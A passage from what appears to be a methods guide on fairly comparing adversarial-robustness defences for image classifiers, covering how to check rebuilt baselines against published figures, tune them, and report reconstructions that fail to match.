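| New defence A | New | 59% |

A scores 4 points higher than B when both are tested under the new conditions, but 11 points lower than B's published figure. The table shows that B scored 2 points lower when rebuilt and another 13 points lower under the new conditions. If the rebuilt version is also 2 points too weak on the new images, A's real lead is 2 points.

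How closely the first run should match the published result depends on what the team could reuse. With the original weights and test images, the two results should differ by no more than a few images, since only random choices in the attack can change. After retraining, they should differ by no more than the usual variation between training runs. If the team has to draw a new test set, the random choice of images adds further variation. For an accuracy near 70% on two separate sets of 300 images, the 95% margin for the difference is about 7 points. The team should set its tolerance before it sees the result, or it may accept a poor rebuild because the low score is convenient.

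The first run against a rebuilt defence should use the original attack, even if it is weak, to check that the reconstruction is correct. Tramèr and colleagues did this with ME-Net. Under the original attack, they measured accuracy of 35% for the standard version and 50% for the adversarially trained one, consistent with the ME-Net paper. When their stronger attack then lowered accuracy to 15% and 32%, a faulty copy of the defence was unlikely to be the cause.

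Levy and colleagues followed the same order and say that their results under the original attacks were similar to the published ones. Their tables omit the published figures, so a reader has to look up five papers to see how similar. The similarity is also weaker evidence than it would be in an exact repetition, because they used different networks for two of the defences and different images for one.

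For the second run, the team should give the baseline as many tuning attempts as the new defence and choose its settings on validation images. Some settings have to change with the test conditions. For example, if the new test uses a budget of 4/255, the team should try training a baseline built for 2/255 at the larger budget. The attacks should include one designed for the baseline and one designed for the new defence. If time allows, the team can also run the new attack under the original conditions to show how much of the baseline's drop in performance comes from the stronger attack and how much from the new images.

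### When the printed result can't be recovered

If the first run fails, the most likely causes are ordinary ones, such as a different pixel scale, a missing preprocessing step, the wrong saved model or an unknown split. If clean accuracy is below the published figure, the problem is in the data or the training, and there is little point in examining the attack. If clean accuracy matches but robust accuracy doesn't, the attack settings are the first thing to check. It is worth writing to the original designers before spending weeks on retraining, because they can often resolve the problem quickly.

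If the gap remains, the team should report both figures, describe what they tried and release their code. They should label the lower result as their own implementation and not claim to have beaten the published defence. If they leave the failed attempt out, the next team will have to repeat the work. The published figure may be wrong, but a failed reconstruction can't establish that without further evidence, such as an inconsistency in the original paper's tables or a fault in its released code.

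Instead of rebuilding B, the team can sometimes test A under B's original conditions and compare it with B's printed result. This requires that the original images are public and that the paper fully describes its network and attack. The comparison is only as good as the original attack, because a printed accuracy of 80% is not a useful target if an informed attacker could reduce it to zero. The team can also add a baseline whose published result it can reproduce, such as standard adversarial training with early stopping, so that at least one comparison rests on a verified re-run.

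When the images are private, only the original group can carry out the first run. The best substitute is for that group to run the new defence on its images and return the result for each one. If it can't, the team can rebuild the baseline on public images, as Levy and colleagues did with the lung CT ensemble, and present the result as a test of the method on other data. The published figure can then appear in the text with its original conditions, but not in the column that ranks the defences.
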